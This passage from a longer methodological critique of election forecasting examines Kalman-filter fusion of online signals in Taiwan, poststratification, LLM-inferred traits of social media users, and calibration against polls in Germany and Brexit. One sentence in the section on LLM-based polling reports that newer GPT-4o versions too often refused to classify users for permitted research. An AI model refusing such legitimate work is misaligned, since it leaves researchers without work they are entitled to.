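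Errors in these variances can make the estimate much less accurate. Akhlaghi and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving along a line and deliberately gave the filter wrong variances. With the right ratio of drift to noise, the mean squared error was 0.051. Assuming 100 times too much drift raised it to 0.098, but assuming 100 times too little raised it to 3.54, because the estimate fell far behind the vehicle. The Taiwanese method is somewhat vulnerable to the second mistake, because if the filter starts with too little drift, the estimate moves little and the researchers then measure little drift.

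### Agreement in place of accuracy

A more basic problem is that the noise formula measures how far a signal is from the filter's prediction, and the prediction comes from the same signals. A signal therefore gets a large weight if it agrees with the others, whether or not they are right.

Suppose three signals put a candidate at 60%, 60% and 50% every day, and the third is correct. Their simple average is 56.7%, and the squared gaps from it are 11, 11 and 44. Weighting each signal by the inverse of its squared gap gives 58.9%. Repeating the calculation with 58.9% in place of the simple average gives 59.9% and leaves the correct signal with less than 1% of the weight. The full method also uses covariances and running averages, but it still gives more weight to signals that agree. Signals may agree because they are accurate, or because the same young and politically keen people produced them.

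The formula also counts a constant offset as noise. If homepage traffic always overestimated Tsai's support by 10 points, it would track changes in her support exactly, but the filter would assign it a noise variance of around 100 and give it almost no weight.

In medicine, forecasters can often avoid this problem. Jahja and colleagues describe a system that estimates current influenza rates in the United States from 308 signals, including searches and visits to health websites. The official rate for each week appears a week later, so forecasters can fit each signal to past rates and measure its noise as the average squared difference from the official rate. After two years, they have about 100 weekly rates to learn from. By contrast, Taiwan elects a president every four years, and by 2016 it had held only one earlier presidential election, in 2012, since Facebook introduced the like button.

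### What happens when all the signals share a bias

The filter reduces random error but does not correct an error that all the signals share. If both signals in the worked example were 5 points higher, at 67% and 55%, the estimate would rise by 1.2 points, from 56.1% to 57.3%, because the two gains add up to 0.24. The filter would therefore keep out about three quarters of the bias after one day.

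The next day's prediction starts from the estimate that is already too high, and the biased signals raise it again. If the drift adds 0.95 to the variance each night, the variance returns to 4, the gains stay the same, and the bias in the estimate after n days is 5 × (1 − 0.762ⁿ).

| Days of biased signals | Bias in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points |
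| 10 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 5.0 points |

*Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (Bach, 2026) derives the general result for weather forecasting, where the Kalman filter is a standard tool. For a single drifting quantity like a vote share, its formula gives a long-run error equal to the full bias of the measurements, whatever the gain. A smaller gain only makes the error take longer to reach that level. If the signals have different biases, the error settles at the average of those biases, weighted by the gains. If the first signal were biased by 5 points and the second were unbiased, the error would be 4 points, because the first signal has four fifths of the total gain.

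This error does not show in the filter's output. After 20 days, the estimate is 5 points off, but its stated variance of 3.05 implies a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The gaps between predictions and signals would also average zero, because the predictions would have risen to the level of the signals.

So an accurate result in Taiwan would mean that the biases in likes, searches, tweets and page visits were small or happened to cancel out, not that the filter had removed them.

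### How accurate the online-only forecast was

The filter ran from 31 October 2015, when the first 30-day averages were available, to election day. Xie and colleagues report the largest error for any candidate at three points in the campaign. The mean absolute error at each point is two thirds of the largest, because the three candidates' errors add up to zero and the largest must therefore be as large as the other two combined.

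| Time before the vote | Largest error | Implied mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.87 points | 3.9 points |
| One week | 4.58 points | 3.1 points |
| One day | 2.59 points | 1.7 points |

The forecast from the day before the vote was about as accurate as the average eve-of-election poll in Jennings and Wlezien's data. The forecasts from a month and a week before the vote were less accurate than the polls in those data at the same points.

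The falling error shows that the estimate moved towards the eventual result, but one election is not enough to tell why. The signals may have become better measures of support, or they may have been accurate all along while voters changed their minds.

The gain for likes, always the largest, gradually declined while the gain for searches rose. Tweets and homepage traffic always had little weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that people searched for the candidates rather randomly until the election became the main topic of the day. They attribute the low weight of tweets and homepage traffic to the fact that those channels were unpopular in Taiwan and their users had mixed attitudes.

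The researchers calculated the gains without the election result, so the gains show only which signals stayed close to the filter's own estimate. They don't measure each signal's power to predict the election, although the researchers read them that way. The large gain for likes means that likes dominated the forecast, but not that they should have. The swap of likes for comments is better evidence, because the researchers compared the resulting forecasts with the actual vote. They could have tested every signal this way, by leaving out each in turn and measuring how much the error grew.

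All the gains also levelled off about a month before the vote, perhaps more because of how the noise was estimated than because of anything voters did. The noise estimates average over all the days so far, so by mid-December each new day made up only about 2% of the average and could hardly change it.

### Smoothing the data twice

Each signal is a 30-day average before it enters the filter. Consecutive values share 29 of their 30 days, so if the daily errors are independent, the errors of consecutive averages have a correlation of 0.97. Chiani and colleagues state that a forecaster can apply the filter day after day only if errors on different days are uncorrelated. Measurements from cameras and other sensors often have correlated errors too, and *Kalman Filtering with Gaussian Processes Measurement Noise* (2019) derives a different estimator for such cases.

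As a result, the filter counts nearly the same evidence again each day. Suppose that support stays constant and a 30-day average has an error variance of 16. Averaging ten independent measurements of this quality would reduce the variance to 1.6, which is a typical error of 1.3 points. Averaging ten consecutive 30-day averages reduces it only to 14.2, a typical error of 3.8 points. The filter would treat the ten averages as independent, although ten days of signals carry hardly more information than one.

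When support is moving, averaging also breaks the assumption that errors have a mean of zero. The data in a 30-day average are 14.5 days old on average, so if a candidate's support rises by a fifth of a point a day, the signal is 2.9 points too low. With the filter's gains set as in the worked example, the filter adds about three more days of delay.

Xie and colleagues consider the stable, clear trend of their estimate a sign that the system works, but the estimate is smoothed twice and would look stable even if the signals had little to do with the vote.

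The smoothing also limits what the estimate can show about late events. The researchers attribute a rise of 3.66 points in Tsai's vote share to a controversy over Chou Tzu-yu, a 16-year-old Taiwanese singer who had displayed Taiwan's flag. Her company released a video of her apology the day before the election. If Tsai's share of likes, tweets, searches and visits had jumped from half to all of them for the last two days, her 30-day averages would have risen by only 3.3 points. Some of the 3.66 points must therefore come from before the video, or from the estimate catching up with signals that were already higher.

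One solution is to give the filter the unaveraged daily shares, since the filter smooths the data anyway. Another is to have the filter also estimate the signal's error as a hidden quantity, with a rule for how quickly that error fades from one day to the next. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) describes this second approach as standard.

### How much the starting values matter

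A Kalman filter needs a starting share for each candidate. Xie and colleagues took these shares from the latest survey by Taiwan Indicators Survey Research, which polled by telephone about every two weeks. The online-only forecast therefore began with a poll, although the large starting variance should have made the poll's effect almost negligible.

To check, the researchers ran the filter again with two other sets of starting shares, one giving each candidate a third of the vote and the other using the average of the four signals. By election day, the choice of starting shares still changed the estimate by up to 1.6 points for Tsai, 1.1 for Chu and 2.7 for Soong. The 2.7-point change is about a fifth of Soong's vote and slightly more than the largest error reported for the final forecast, although Xie and colleagues conclude that the forecast is insensitive to the starting values. A different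 start could have made the headline figure of 2.59 noticeably better or worse.

It is also odd that the starting shares had any effect after eleven weeks. Suppose each of the four signals had an independent error of about 10 points. With a starting variance of 1, changing a candidate's starting share by 20 points would alter the first day's estimate by only 0.05 points, and later estimates by even less. The starting shares more likely had their effect through the variances. A poor starting share produces large gaps on the first day, and these remain in the running averages from which the researchers calculate the noise and the drift. This can change the weights on the signals for the rest of the campaign.

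In a second test, the researchers changed the starting variance from 1 to 0, and the resulting lines almost coincided. This suggests that the starting variance has little effect on the estimates, but the starting shares still made a difference.

### One election, forecast after the result

Xie and colleagues did not publish a forecast before the vote. They presented the first version of their work at a conference in June 2016, five months after the vote. The abstract of *Wisdom of fusion* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives errors of 0.30 to 2.85 points for a forecast that combined online data with polls. The 2018 version gives most prominence to the online-only forecast.

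Nothing suggests that the researchers adjusted their method to fit the result, but they had many reasonable options and could see how each one performed. They could use likes or comments, a window of 30 days or 7, and any of three sets of starting shares, and those choices alone give twelve forecasts. If the errors varied by a point or two between them, the best of the twelve would look impressive even if the method were mediocre.

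The evidence is also limited, because the campaign's 78 daily estimates can be compared with only one election result. That result provides just two independent figures, since the three candidates' errors add up to zero.

### The case for combining signals

One of Xie and colleagues' two main arguments for fusion is that it filters out noise, including fake activity on a single platform. This is true to an extent. If four signals each have an independent error of 8 points, their average has an error of 4 points. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 6.3 points, which is still smaller than that of any one signal.

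They also argue that a forecaster who uses several platforms depends less on any one of them. Likes worked well in Taiwan, but they may not work elsewhere, and nobody can know in advance which signal will be best. Combining signals spreads that risk, though it did so rather unevenly in Taiwan. When the researchers replaced likes with comments, the largest error more than doubled. The filter did not protect the forecast because it could not detect that comments were a bad signal.

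The researchers point out that earlier election forecasters used Kalman filters either to analyse an election after the result was known or to predict one using data from several past elections. The researchers' version needs only data from the current campaign. This makes it easy to apply in a new country, but also means the filter cannot detect a shared bias.

### Adding a bias term for each signal

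The obvious remedy is to stop assuming that the signals are right on average. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* describes the usual approach, in which the forecaster adds each bias to the hidden quantities and estimates it along with everything else. For the Taiwanese signals, the second equation would become

s(i, c, k) = x(c, k) + b(i, c) + r(i, c, k),

where b(i, c) is the constant amount by which signal i overstates candidate c. A signal with a steady offset, such as the homepage traffic in the earlier example, would no longer count as noisy.

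In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman combined 66 polls by five organisations from the 2004 Australian election into a daily estimate, using a Kalman filter with a bias term for each organisation. The polls measured support for the governing Coalition against Labor. An opt-in online poll understated Coalition support by 5.7 points, while the best telephone pollster had almost no bias.

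Jackman could estimate these biases only because he already knew the result and required his estimates of daily support to end there. Without that constraint, he writes, "the model unravels". If the signals put a candidate at 60%, 58% and 50%, true support could be 56%, with biases of +4, +2 and −6 points, or 50%, with biases of +10, +8 and 0. Every other level of support fits the data equally well. More days of the same signals do not help, because they provide information only about the differences between the biases, not their sizes.

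Before an election, the forecaster has to get the missing information elsewhere. The forecaster can assume that the biases average zero. Jackman did this in an earlier version of his analysis, but the election result showed that the five organisations had understated the Coalition by 2.8 points on average. The forecaster can also reuse the biases from the previous election, which for likes in Taiwan would have meant relying on 2012 alone. A third option is to estimate the biases from current polls. The polls would then set the level of the forecast, so any bias in them would carry over into it, and the online signals would mainly show how support had changed since the last poll.

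## Using polls for the voters whom online data miss

Xie and colleagues also used polls to correct for the age of internet users. Their online-offline forecast takes the votes of people aged 20 to 50 from the fused online signals and those of older people, fewer of whom were online, from telephone polls by Taiwan Indicators Survey Research (TISR). In the notation of the Kalman filter, the forecast for candidate c on day k is

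y(c, k) = w₂₀₋₅₀ × x̂⁻(c, k) + w₅₀₋₆₀ × z₅₀₋₆₀(c, k) + w₆₀₋₇₀ × z₆₀₋₇₀(c, k) + w₇₀₊ × z₇₀₊(c, k).

Here x̂⁻ is the online estimate before the filter uses that day's signals. Each z is the candidate's support among one age group in the latest TISR poll, and each w is that group's share of the population, according to Taiwan's Ministry of the Interior.

The researchers had polls from 19 organisations. They chose TISR because it polled most often and because its October results were closest to the average of the polls without a political leaning.

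### A worked example

The weights and shares in this example are invented for illustration.

| Age group | Source | Weight | Candidate's share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–50 | Online signals | 0.55 | 62% | 34.1 |
| 50–60 | Latest poll | 0.20 | 54% | 10.8 |
| 60–70 | Latest poll | 0.14 | 48% | 6.7 |
| Over 70 | Latest poll | 0.11 | 42% | 4.6 |
| All | | 1.00 | | 56.2 |

The online signals alone would have put the candidate at 62%. If that figure is 6 points too high for people under 50, the combined forecast is 0.55 × 6 = 3.3 points too high. Using polls for the other 45% of the electorate reduces the effect of the online error on the forecast, but does not correct the estimate for people under 50.

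The polls also add errors, because each age group contains few people. If a poll of 1,000 reached the age groups in proportion to their size, it would include 200 people aged 50 to 60, 140 aged 60 to 70 and 110 over 70. The margins of error would be about 7, 8 and 9 points. These errors are independent and have small weights in the forecast, so together they add a margin of only about 2 points. A forecaster could reduce this margin by averaging the last two or three polls, but some of the data would be older.

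### Undecided respondents and turnout

The candidates' online shares add up to 100%, but their support in a poll does not, because some respondents are undecided. Suppose a fifth of each older group is undecided and the table gives shares among decided respondents. Using the unadjusted support rates (43%, 38% and 34%) would lower the candidate's forecast from 56.2% to 51.8%, and the forecasts for all the candidates would add up to only 91%. The forecaster therefore has to rescale the poll figures first, a step that Xie and colleagues do not describe. Rescaling within each age group assumes that undecided pensioners will vote like other pensioners, which is more plausible than assuming they will vote like everyone else.

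The weights are also a problem because they describe the population rather than the people who vote. If 60% of people under 50 and 74% of older people had voted, the younger group would have made up half of voters instead of 55%, and the forecast in the example would fall from 56.2% to 55.6%. Those turnout rates would fit the overall turnout in 2016. Turnout therefore affects the forecast here much less than undecided voters do, though it would matter more if young and old disagreed more strongly.

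### Whether online activity represents people under 50

The most doubtful assumption is that the online estimate describes voters under 50. The signals don't include users' ages, so a like from a 65-year-old counts towards the online estimate, and the polls then count that person's age group again. Suppose a fifth of the online activity in the example came from people over 50, who gave the candidate 50%. An online figure of 62% would then imply 65% among younger users, and the forecast would be more than a point and a half too low.

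The researchers also used the same online estimate to represent the whole electorate in the online-only forecast and only people under 50 in the online-offline forecast. It cannot be right for both groups unless younger and older people vote alike. The estimate's final figures were close to the result for the whole electorate, so if the generations voted very differently, it must have been less accurate for people under 50.

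Even if everyone who clicked had been under 50, active users may not be typical of their age group. Xie and colleagues could have checked this with data they already had. TISR reported support in six age groups, but the formula discards the three under 50. With 550 respondents under 50, the margin of error would be about 4 points, small enough to reveal a 6-point gap between the poll and the online estimate. The gap would not show which source was wrong, because young people are also hard to reach by telephone. But if it appeared in every poll, the forecaster would have good reason to distrust at least one of the two sources.

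### What individual answers make possible

The online-offline forecast is a crude form of poststratification, which means estimating support within each population group and then weighting the groups by their true size:

estimate = Σ N(j) × ŷ(j) / Σ N(j), summed over the groups j,

where N(j) is the number of people in group j and ŷ(j) is the estimated support among them. The Taiwanese forecast has only four groups because the online data record nothing about individuals. With individual data, a forecaster can use thousands.

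The best-known example is *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). For the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, Xbox users could answer a daily poll that asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. The first time they took part, they also gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The researchers collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

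Combining all eight traits gives 176,256 groups, or about two respondents per group, so a simple average within each group would be useless. Wang and colleagues instead used multilevel regression, which estimates a group's opinion from the opinions of everyone who shares some of its traits. For people who supported one of the two main candidates, the model was

log-odds of supporting Obama = β₀ + β₁ × (Obama's 2008 share in the state) + b(state) + b(education) + b(sex) + b(age) + b(race) + b(party) + b(ideology) + b(2008 vote).

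The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of supporting Obama. Each b is how much a trait raises or lowers the log-odds. The model pulls the b values towards zero, most strongly for traits that few respondents share, so a few unusual people cannot produce an extreme estimate. A second model of the same form estimated how many people supported either main candidate.

In this model, being a woman shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every age, so the estimate for women over 65 draws on all the women and all the older people in the sample. The sample was so large that the 7% who were women numbered about 24,000. The model estimated Obama's support among women over 65 at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll, a survey of people leaving polling stations.

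The researchers weighted the groups using a 2008 exit poll of 101,638 voters, which, unlike a census, recorded party and past vote. Everyone in an exit poll has voted, so these weights also account for turnout, but the researchers had to assume that the 2012 electorate had the same make-up as the 2008 one.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate missed Obama's 52% of the two-party vote by 0.6 points. In the last few days, it was closer to the result than Pollster.com's average of conventional polls. Its mean absolute error across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points.

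This is an impressive correction of a very unrepresentative sample, but knowing how people had voted in 2008 helped the researchers a lot. Most voters support the same party from one election to the next, so the researchers mainly needed the sample to estimate how many had switched. Using Obama's 2008 share as the forecast would have missed by only 1.7 points. The Xbox users had also stated their voting intention, which people don't do when they like a post or search for a name.

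### Why age and sex are not enough

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues) found that events in the 2012 campaign changed who answered polls more than how people intended to vote. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers for party as well as demographic traits, much of the apparent movement in opinion disappeared, because it had come from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates.

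If a group of young men is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and 95% of the Democrats and 5% of the Republicans support Obama, his true support in the group is 50%. If 8% of the Democrats but 10% of the Republicans answer a poll after he does badly in a debate, his support among respondents is 45%, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by age and sex cannot correct this because everyone in the group is a young man. Weighting by party as well would bring the estimate back to 50%.

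No census counts Democrats and Republicans, and people sometimes change party. *Non-Representative Surveys* describes how researchers addressed this problem for the 2016 US election by combining individuals' leanings from the voter file with polls of party identification. In Taiwan, a forecaster could use the previous presidential vote instead, although respondents sometimes misremember how they voted.

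### Inferring the traits of social media users

Social media users rarely state their age, education or past vote, so a forecaster has to infer these traits before applying poststratification. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025) uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to do this for Twitter users who mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 US election. The researchers gave the model each user's name, self-description and recent tweets, and asked it to choose the most likely categories for traits such as age, income and vote. They also paid people to label 4,459 of the same users.

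The published comparison of 2020 votes covers 3,537 users. The human and the model both assigned 2,860 of them to Biden or Trump, and the two assignments matched in 97% of those cases. They matched much less often on who would vote at all. People expected 354 of the users to stay at home, and the model classified only 71 of those 354 as non-voters.

Agreement on other traits was only moderate. The researchers calculate that in a sample of 1,000, using the model instead of a human rater would put about 590 more people in the highest income group and classify 183 more as graduates. Nobody knows the users' true traits, but with differences this large, the human, the model or both must have put many people in the wrong groups.

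Searching for tweets about Trump and Biden creates a further bias, because the chance of finding a user may depend on the candidate that user supports. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction to the regression, based on a method by Gary King and Langche Zeng for samples that contain too many cases of one outcome. The original method requires an outside figure for how common the outcome is in the population. For a vote share, that figure has to come from polls or a past election, so the method can't rely on social media data alone.

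The resulting state estimates for 2020 were about as accurate as those of FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged polls. However, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 after that election, so its training text probably included the result.

The 2024 election was a fairer test because the model, a version of GPT-4o, had been trained on data up to October 2023 and could not have known the outcome. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) published estimates before the vote. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes the full method and compares its five polls with the result.

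Cerina found users of X by searching for the candidates' names and, to include people less interested in politics, for trending topics. The model removed organisations, automated accounts and people outside the United States. Once the sample contained enough people with a given combination of sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote, the program rejected further users of that type. It also limited how often the same user could be included, so that prolific accounts did not dominate. The model then inferred each remaining user's vote from their posts, and Cerina applied multilevel regression and poststratification to the model's answers.

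The final poll, of just over 1,000 users in late October, predicted the winner in every state except Nevada. But only six states had changed sides since 2020, so copying that year's map would have been right in 45 of 51 contests. The poll's estimates of the lead are more informative than the number of winners it predicted correctly.

| Measure | Final poll of X users |
|---|---|
| Error in the national lead | 3.3 points too favourable to Harris |
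| Root mean square error of the lead, all states | 7.3 points |
| Root mean square error of the lead, seven swing states | About 3 points |
| State results inside the 90% intervals | 61% |

The national error was close to that of the average of 25 polls that Chooi examined, which missed the lead by 3.1 points. In the states, Cerina found the poll was about as accurate as the average pollster's. However, the method's intervals were far too narrow.

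Cerina's poll was badly wrong about some groups. It showed the lead among Hispanic voters moving only 1.1 points towards Trump since 2020, while other polls showed a shift of 18.9 points. Cerina suspects that the model relied on stereotypes and classified many conservative Hispanic users as white. If so, weighting by race could not have solved the problem, because the race labels depended on how people voted.

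Other polls showed a shift of 21.4 points among the youngest voters, while Cerina's showed 1.9. Part of the gap arose because pollsters use different age bands, but Cerina's sample also had too few of the youngest and oldest users. This is a problem for the Taiwanese approach, which relies on online data specifically for younger voters.

The polls also overstated minor candidates. Across all five, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s state-level vote share was too high by an average of 3.6 points. One possible cause is that the model was trained on text written in 2023, when he was polling much better.

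These models are now several generations old. Newer ones may infer traits more accurately, but Cerina kept using an older version of GPT-4o throughout the campaign because newer versions too often refused to classify users.

A forecaster cannot make any of these corrections without information about users. *X inconsistent with voter behavior* (2026) counted posts about the two main contenders in Hungary's April 2026 election, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his challenger Péter Magyar. More than four fifths of the posts were about Orbán, but no party won close to that share of the vote. Some of the posts probably came from people abroad, where Orbán is much better known than Magyar. A forecaster using Cerina's method would have tried to remove those users before estimating anyone's vote.

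### When poststratification removes the bias

Like the weighting of telephone polls, poststratification works only if the people in the data resemble the rest of their group. Let w(j) be group j's share of the electorate, s(j) its share of the data and y(j) its true support for a candidate. Let d(j) be the amount by which support among the group's members in the data exceeds y(j). Then

error before weighting = Σ [s(j) − w(j)] × y(j) + Σ s(j) × d(j)

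error after weighting = Σ w(j) × d(j).

Weighting removes the bias that comes from over- and under-represented groups, but not the bias that comes from differences between sampled and unsampled people in the same group. Cerina and Duch use the term "ignorability" for the assumption that these differences are zero.

In the next example, people under 50 make up 55% of voters and give candidate A 60% of their votes, while older voters give A 48%, so A's true share is 54.6%. People under 50 produce 90% of the online data. The last column uses the unweighted online share for everyone under 50, as in Taiwan, and assumes that polls of older voters are correct.

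| Online users compared with others their age | Online share, unweighted | Online share, weighted by age | Online-offline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical in both groups | 58.8 | 54.6 | 53.9 |
| 5 points keener on A in both groups | 63.8 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| Typical under 50, 12 points keener on A over 50 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.6 |

In the first row, the online-offline forecast is slightly too low because some older users are counted as younger ones. In the second, it is about 2 points too high, compared with 5 for weighting by age. Its error is smaller only because accurate polls replace the older users' online data.

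The third row is the best case for the Taiwanese method. The few older people who are active online may be very unlike others their age, so replacing them with poll respondents helps, whereas giving them more weight does not.

A pollster could find out whether younger users are typical of their age group by asking respondents under 50 whether they have liked a candidate's post, then comparing how those who have and those who haven't plan to vote. If a third of 550 respondents said yes, the margin of error for the difference would be about 9 points. Combining five polls would reduce it to about 4 points, enough to detect a gap of 5, but at TISR's rate of one poll every 15 days this would take most of the campaign.

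## Calibrating online signals against polls over time

The Taiwanese forecasts used online shares without correcting them, but a forecaster who doubts the level of a signal may still trust its changes over time. Calibration means rescaling the signal to agree with polls or past results, then using it to track changes that polls have not yet measured.

### Three ways to calibrate

The simplest method uses a correction factor, which is a candidate's poll share divided by their online share on the same earlier date. The forecaster multiplies each candidate's current online share by their factor, then rescales the results so that all candidates' shares add up to 100%.

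| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier poll | 40 | 60 |
| Earlier online share | 50 | 50 |
| Correction factor | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Online share today | 55 | 45 |
| Online share today × factor | 44 | 54 |
| Rescaled to 100 | 44.9 | 55.1 |

The earlier figures imply that A's supporters were 1.5 times as active online, per person, as B's. If that ratio has not changed, an online split of 55 to 45 corresponds to true support of about 44.9% for A. Assuming a constant ratio is weaker than the Taiwanese assumption that all candidates' supporters are equally active, but it fails if one side becomes more enthusiastic after the forecaster calculates the ratio.

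Unusual online activity on the day the forecaster calculates the factor will also distort later forecasts. Suppose a scandal had pushed A's online share to 60% on the day of the poll. The factors would be 0.67 and 1.5, and when the online share fell back to 50%, the forecast for A would drop to 30.8%, although no voter had changed their mind. Averaging the online share over a week or more around the poll reduces this risk.

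A regression uses many polls instead of one. The forecaster fits the equation

poll share(c, k) = a + b × online share(c, k − L) + error

to the days that have polls, and then puts today's online share into it. The constant a absorbs a steady offset, b is the number of points by which the polls move when the signal moves by one point, and L is a lag in days, in case online behaviour changes before the polls do.

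In the table, A's online share rose by 5 points, and the correction factor turned this into a rise of 4.9 points. If past data had given b = 0.2, a regression would add only 1 point. A noisy signal gets a small b. If the signal is worthless, b is close to zero and the forecast is close to the average of past polls. The forecaster needs many polls to fit the regression, though, and support must have changed between them. If A had 40% in every poll, the forecaster could not estimate how A's support changes with the signal.

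The third method adds polls to the Kalman filter as another measurement. Each new poll moves the estimate towards its result, and online signals move the estimate on the days between polls. If the filter includes a bias term for each online signal and assumes the polls are unbiased, it recalibrates the signals with every poll. Without bias terms, it averages the polls and signals even though their levels differ.

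### Correction factors in four German elections

In a study published in 2024, researchers tested correction factors on Google searches made before the German federal elections of 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. For each party, they combined searches for its abbreviation and its leading candidates. They limited the searches to Google's "Law & Government" category so that *Grüne* would mean the Green party and not the colour. They then averaged the searches over windows of eight lengths, from 7 to 91 days, ending on each of the 150 days before the vote, which gave 1,200 windows per election.

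The researchers made three forecasts from each window. The first used search shares alone. For the second, they multiplied each party's search share by a factor from the previous election, which was the party's result divided by its search share in the matching window. For the third, they used polls by the company Infratest dimap, which appeared about every two weeks. They divided each party's share in a poll by its search share since the previous poll and applied that factor until the next poll.

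The benchmark was the latest Infratest dimap poll, unadjusted. The table shows how often each forecast had a smaller average error than that poll across all 150 distances from the vote, using 91-day windows.

| Election | Searches alone | Weighted by past result | Weighted by polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2013 | 66% | 0% | 29% |
| 2017 | 97% | 32% | 73% |
| 2021 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

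The researchers conclude that combining searches with polls works better than using searches alone. That was true in 2009 and 2021, but in 2013 and 2017 searches alone beat the polls more often than the weighted version did. The polls were unusually poor in 2017, so calibrating the searches against them probably made the forecasts less accurate.

A forecaster could not have known in advance which kind of year it would be. One who had studied 2013 and 2017 would have trusted searches alone in 2021 and done worse than the plain poll at every distance. Results for 2021 were similar when the researchers included three shorter widths. Searches alone won in 35 of 600 cases, searches weighted by past results in 2, and searches weighted by polls in 147.

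The percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two neighbouring 91-day windows share 90 days, and all 150 windows cover only 240 days, too few for three separate windows. A score of 97% is therefore closer to two or three independent wins than to 145. It also doesn't show whether the searches won by a tenth of a point or by three points. The researchers chose the search terms partly by checking which ones predicted the known results best, which a forecaster could not have done before the vote.

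Short windows gave erratic forecasts because the accuracy of a 7-day average depended heavily on which week it covered. The researchers therefore recommend wide windows, although these reflect real changes more slowly.

Correction factors based on past election results performed badly. They can fail, for example, when a party is new. Suppose the AfD had attracted 15% of searches before both the 2013 and 2017 elections. It won 4.7% in 2013, so the factor would be 0.31 and the forecast for 2017 would again be 4.7%. It actually won 12.6%. People who looked the party up out of curiosity in 2013 might have been voting for it by 2017, and a factor from 2013 cannot reflect that change. The AfD had no earlier result in 2013, so the researchers left its search share for that election unadjusted.

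### Tweets and polls before the Brexit referendum

Hendrickx and colleagues used a simplified Kalman filter to combine tweets with polls before the British referendum of 23 June 2016 on leaving the European Union. An algorithm sorted 23 million tweets and kept those it rated more than 70% likely to support one side. About 2% passed, and 63% of those favoured Remain, but Leave won with 51.9% of the vote.

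The researchers turned the tweets into daily shares from 1 March and collected 97 polls, 64 of them conducted online. At first the two sources seemed unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. The researchers then smoothed the Twitter series and shifted it forward by 0 to 23 days to find the best match. The best shift was 15 days in one version of this procedure and 16 in the other three, but the correlation never exceeded 0.25.

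The researchers adopted the 16-day gap between the Twitter and poll series. Polls took about three days from the first interview to publication, so they attributed 2 of the 16 days to the polls being out of date and the other 14 to Twitter being ahead of public opinion. They shifted both series accordingly, then merged them by starting each day from the Twitter share and moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards the polls. This fraction is called the Kalman gain. Nobody knew the right gain, so they tried 0.43, 0.75 and 0.95.

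The filter had no bias term, which matters a great deal when the sources are so far apart. Suppose the tweets put Remain at 63% and the polls put it at 50%. The three gains would give estimates of 57.4%, 53.3% and 50.7%, while the actual result was 48.1%. The estimate gets worse as Twitter gets more weight. The method requires the differences between the two sources to average zero. Hendrickx and colleagues found that the differences leaned towards Remain, but still considered the method adequate. Subtracting the average difference from the Twitter series before merging would have been a simple improvement.

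With the two lower gains, the merged series showed Leave rising strongly in the last days before the vote, while the polls showed it falling. The researchers conclude that the series predicted the outcome better than the polls did, but they base this on the direction of the line and don't state a final vote share. The merged series could have shown Leave rising from 35% to 42%, for example, which would still have pointed to a loss.

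The shift also makes the late rise hard to interpret. The Twitter figure for referendum day came from tweets written on 9 June, so the merged series left out tweets from the last two weeks of the campaign. And because the researchers had moved the polls back by two days, the last two days of the series seem to use only Twitter data.

### Whether Twitter runs ahead of the polls

Hendrickx and colleagues support their 16-day gap by citing a gap of about 10 days in the 2016 US presidential campaign. In *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016) collected 171 million tweets by 11 million users mentioning Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. They trained an algorithm on tweets with partisan hashtags, and each day assigned every user to the candidate most of their tweets supported. They then compared Clinton's share of users with her share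 in the *New York Times* average of national polls, leaving out undecided voters and minor candidates.

A 21-day average of the Twitter data matched the polls most closely, but the researchers' main comparison used a 13-day average, which gave a lag of 10 days and this equation:

Clinton's poll share = 41.5 + 0.185 × her Twitter share.

The fitted line had a correlation of 0.93 with the polls and typically differed from them by 0.31 points. The estimated level of support comes almost entirely from the polls. If Clinton's Twitter share rose from 55% to 65%, her estimated support would rise only from 51.7% to 53.5%, and even if every user supported her, the estimate would be 60%. Bovet and colleagues say Twitter can't give the exact percentage of support and present their method as a way to follow trends.

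A lag chosen because it fits best is weak evidence that one series leads the other. Among 24 possible lags, one will always fit best, even if the two series are unrelated. Hendrickx and colleagues fitted their lag to three months of data, smoothed over about two weeks, which leaves six or seven separate stretches. If the polls moved equally slowly, two unrelated series of that length would typically show a correlation of around 0.4, positive or negative, but theirs was only 0.25. Their four versions agree on the lag, but they all use the same tweets and polls, so this agreement adds little evidence.

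Smoothing makes a lead even harder to date. *Who's Tweeting About the President* (2020) compares tweets about Barack Obama with surveys of his approval. After adjustment for demographic traits, the two showed similar long-term trends but differed greatly in finer detail. Smoothing keeps the slow trends, on which the sources are most likely to agree, and removes the quick changes that would show which one moved first.

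Bovet and colleagues have better evidence, because they also tested their equation on new data. They fitted everything to the period from June to the end of August, which gave a lag of 11 days, and from then until the election they predicted the poll average seven days ahead.

| Prediction of the poll average, seven days ahead | Root mean square error |
|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.40 points |
| Constant at the average level of the polls | 0.83 points |
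| Straight line through the last three weeks of polls | 1.19 points |

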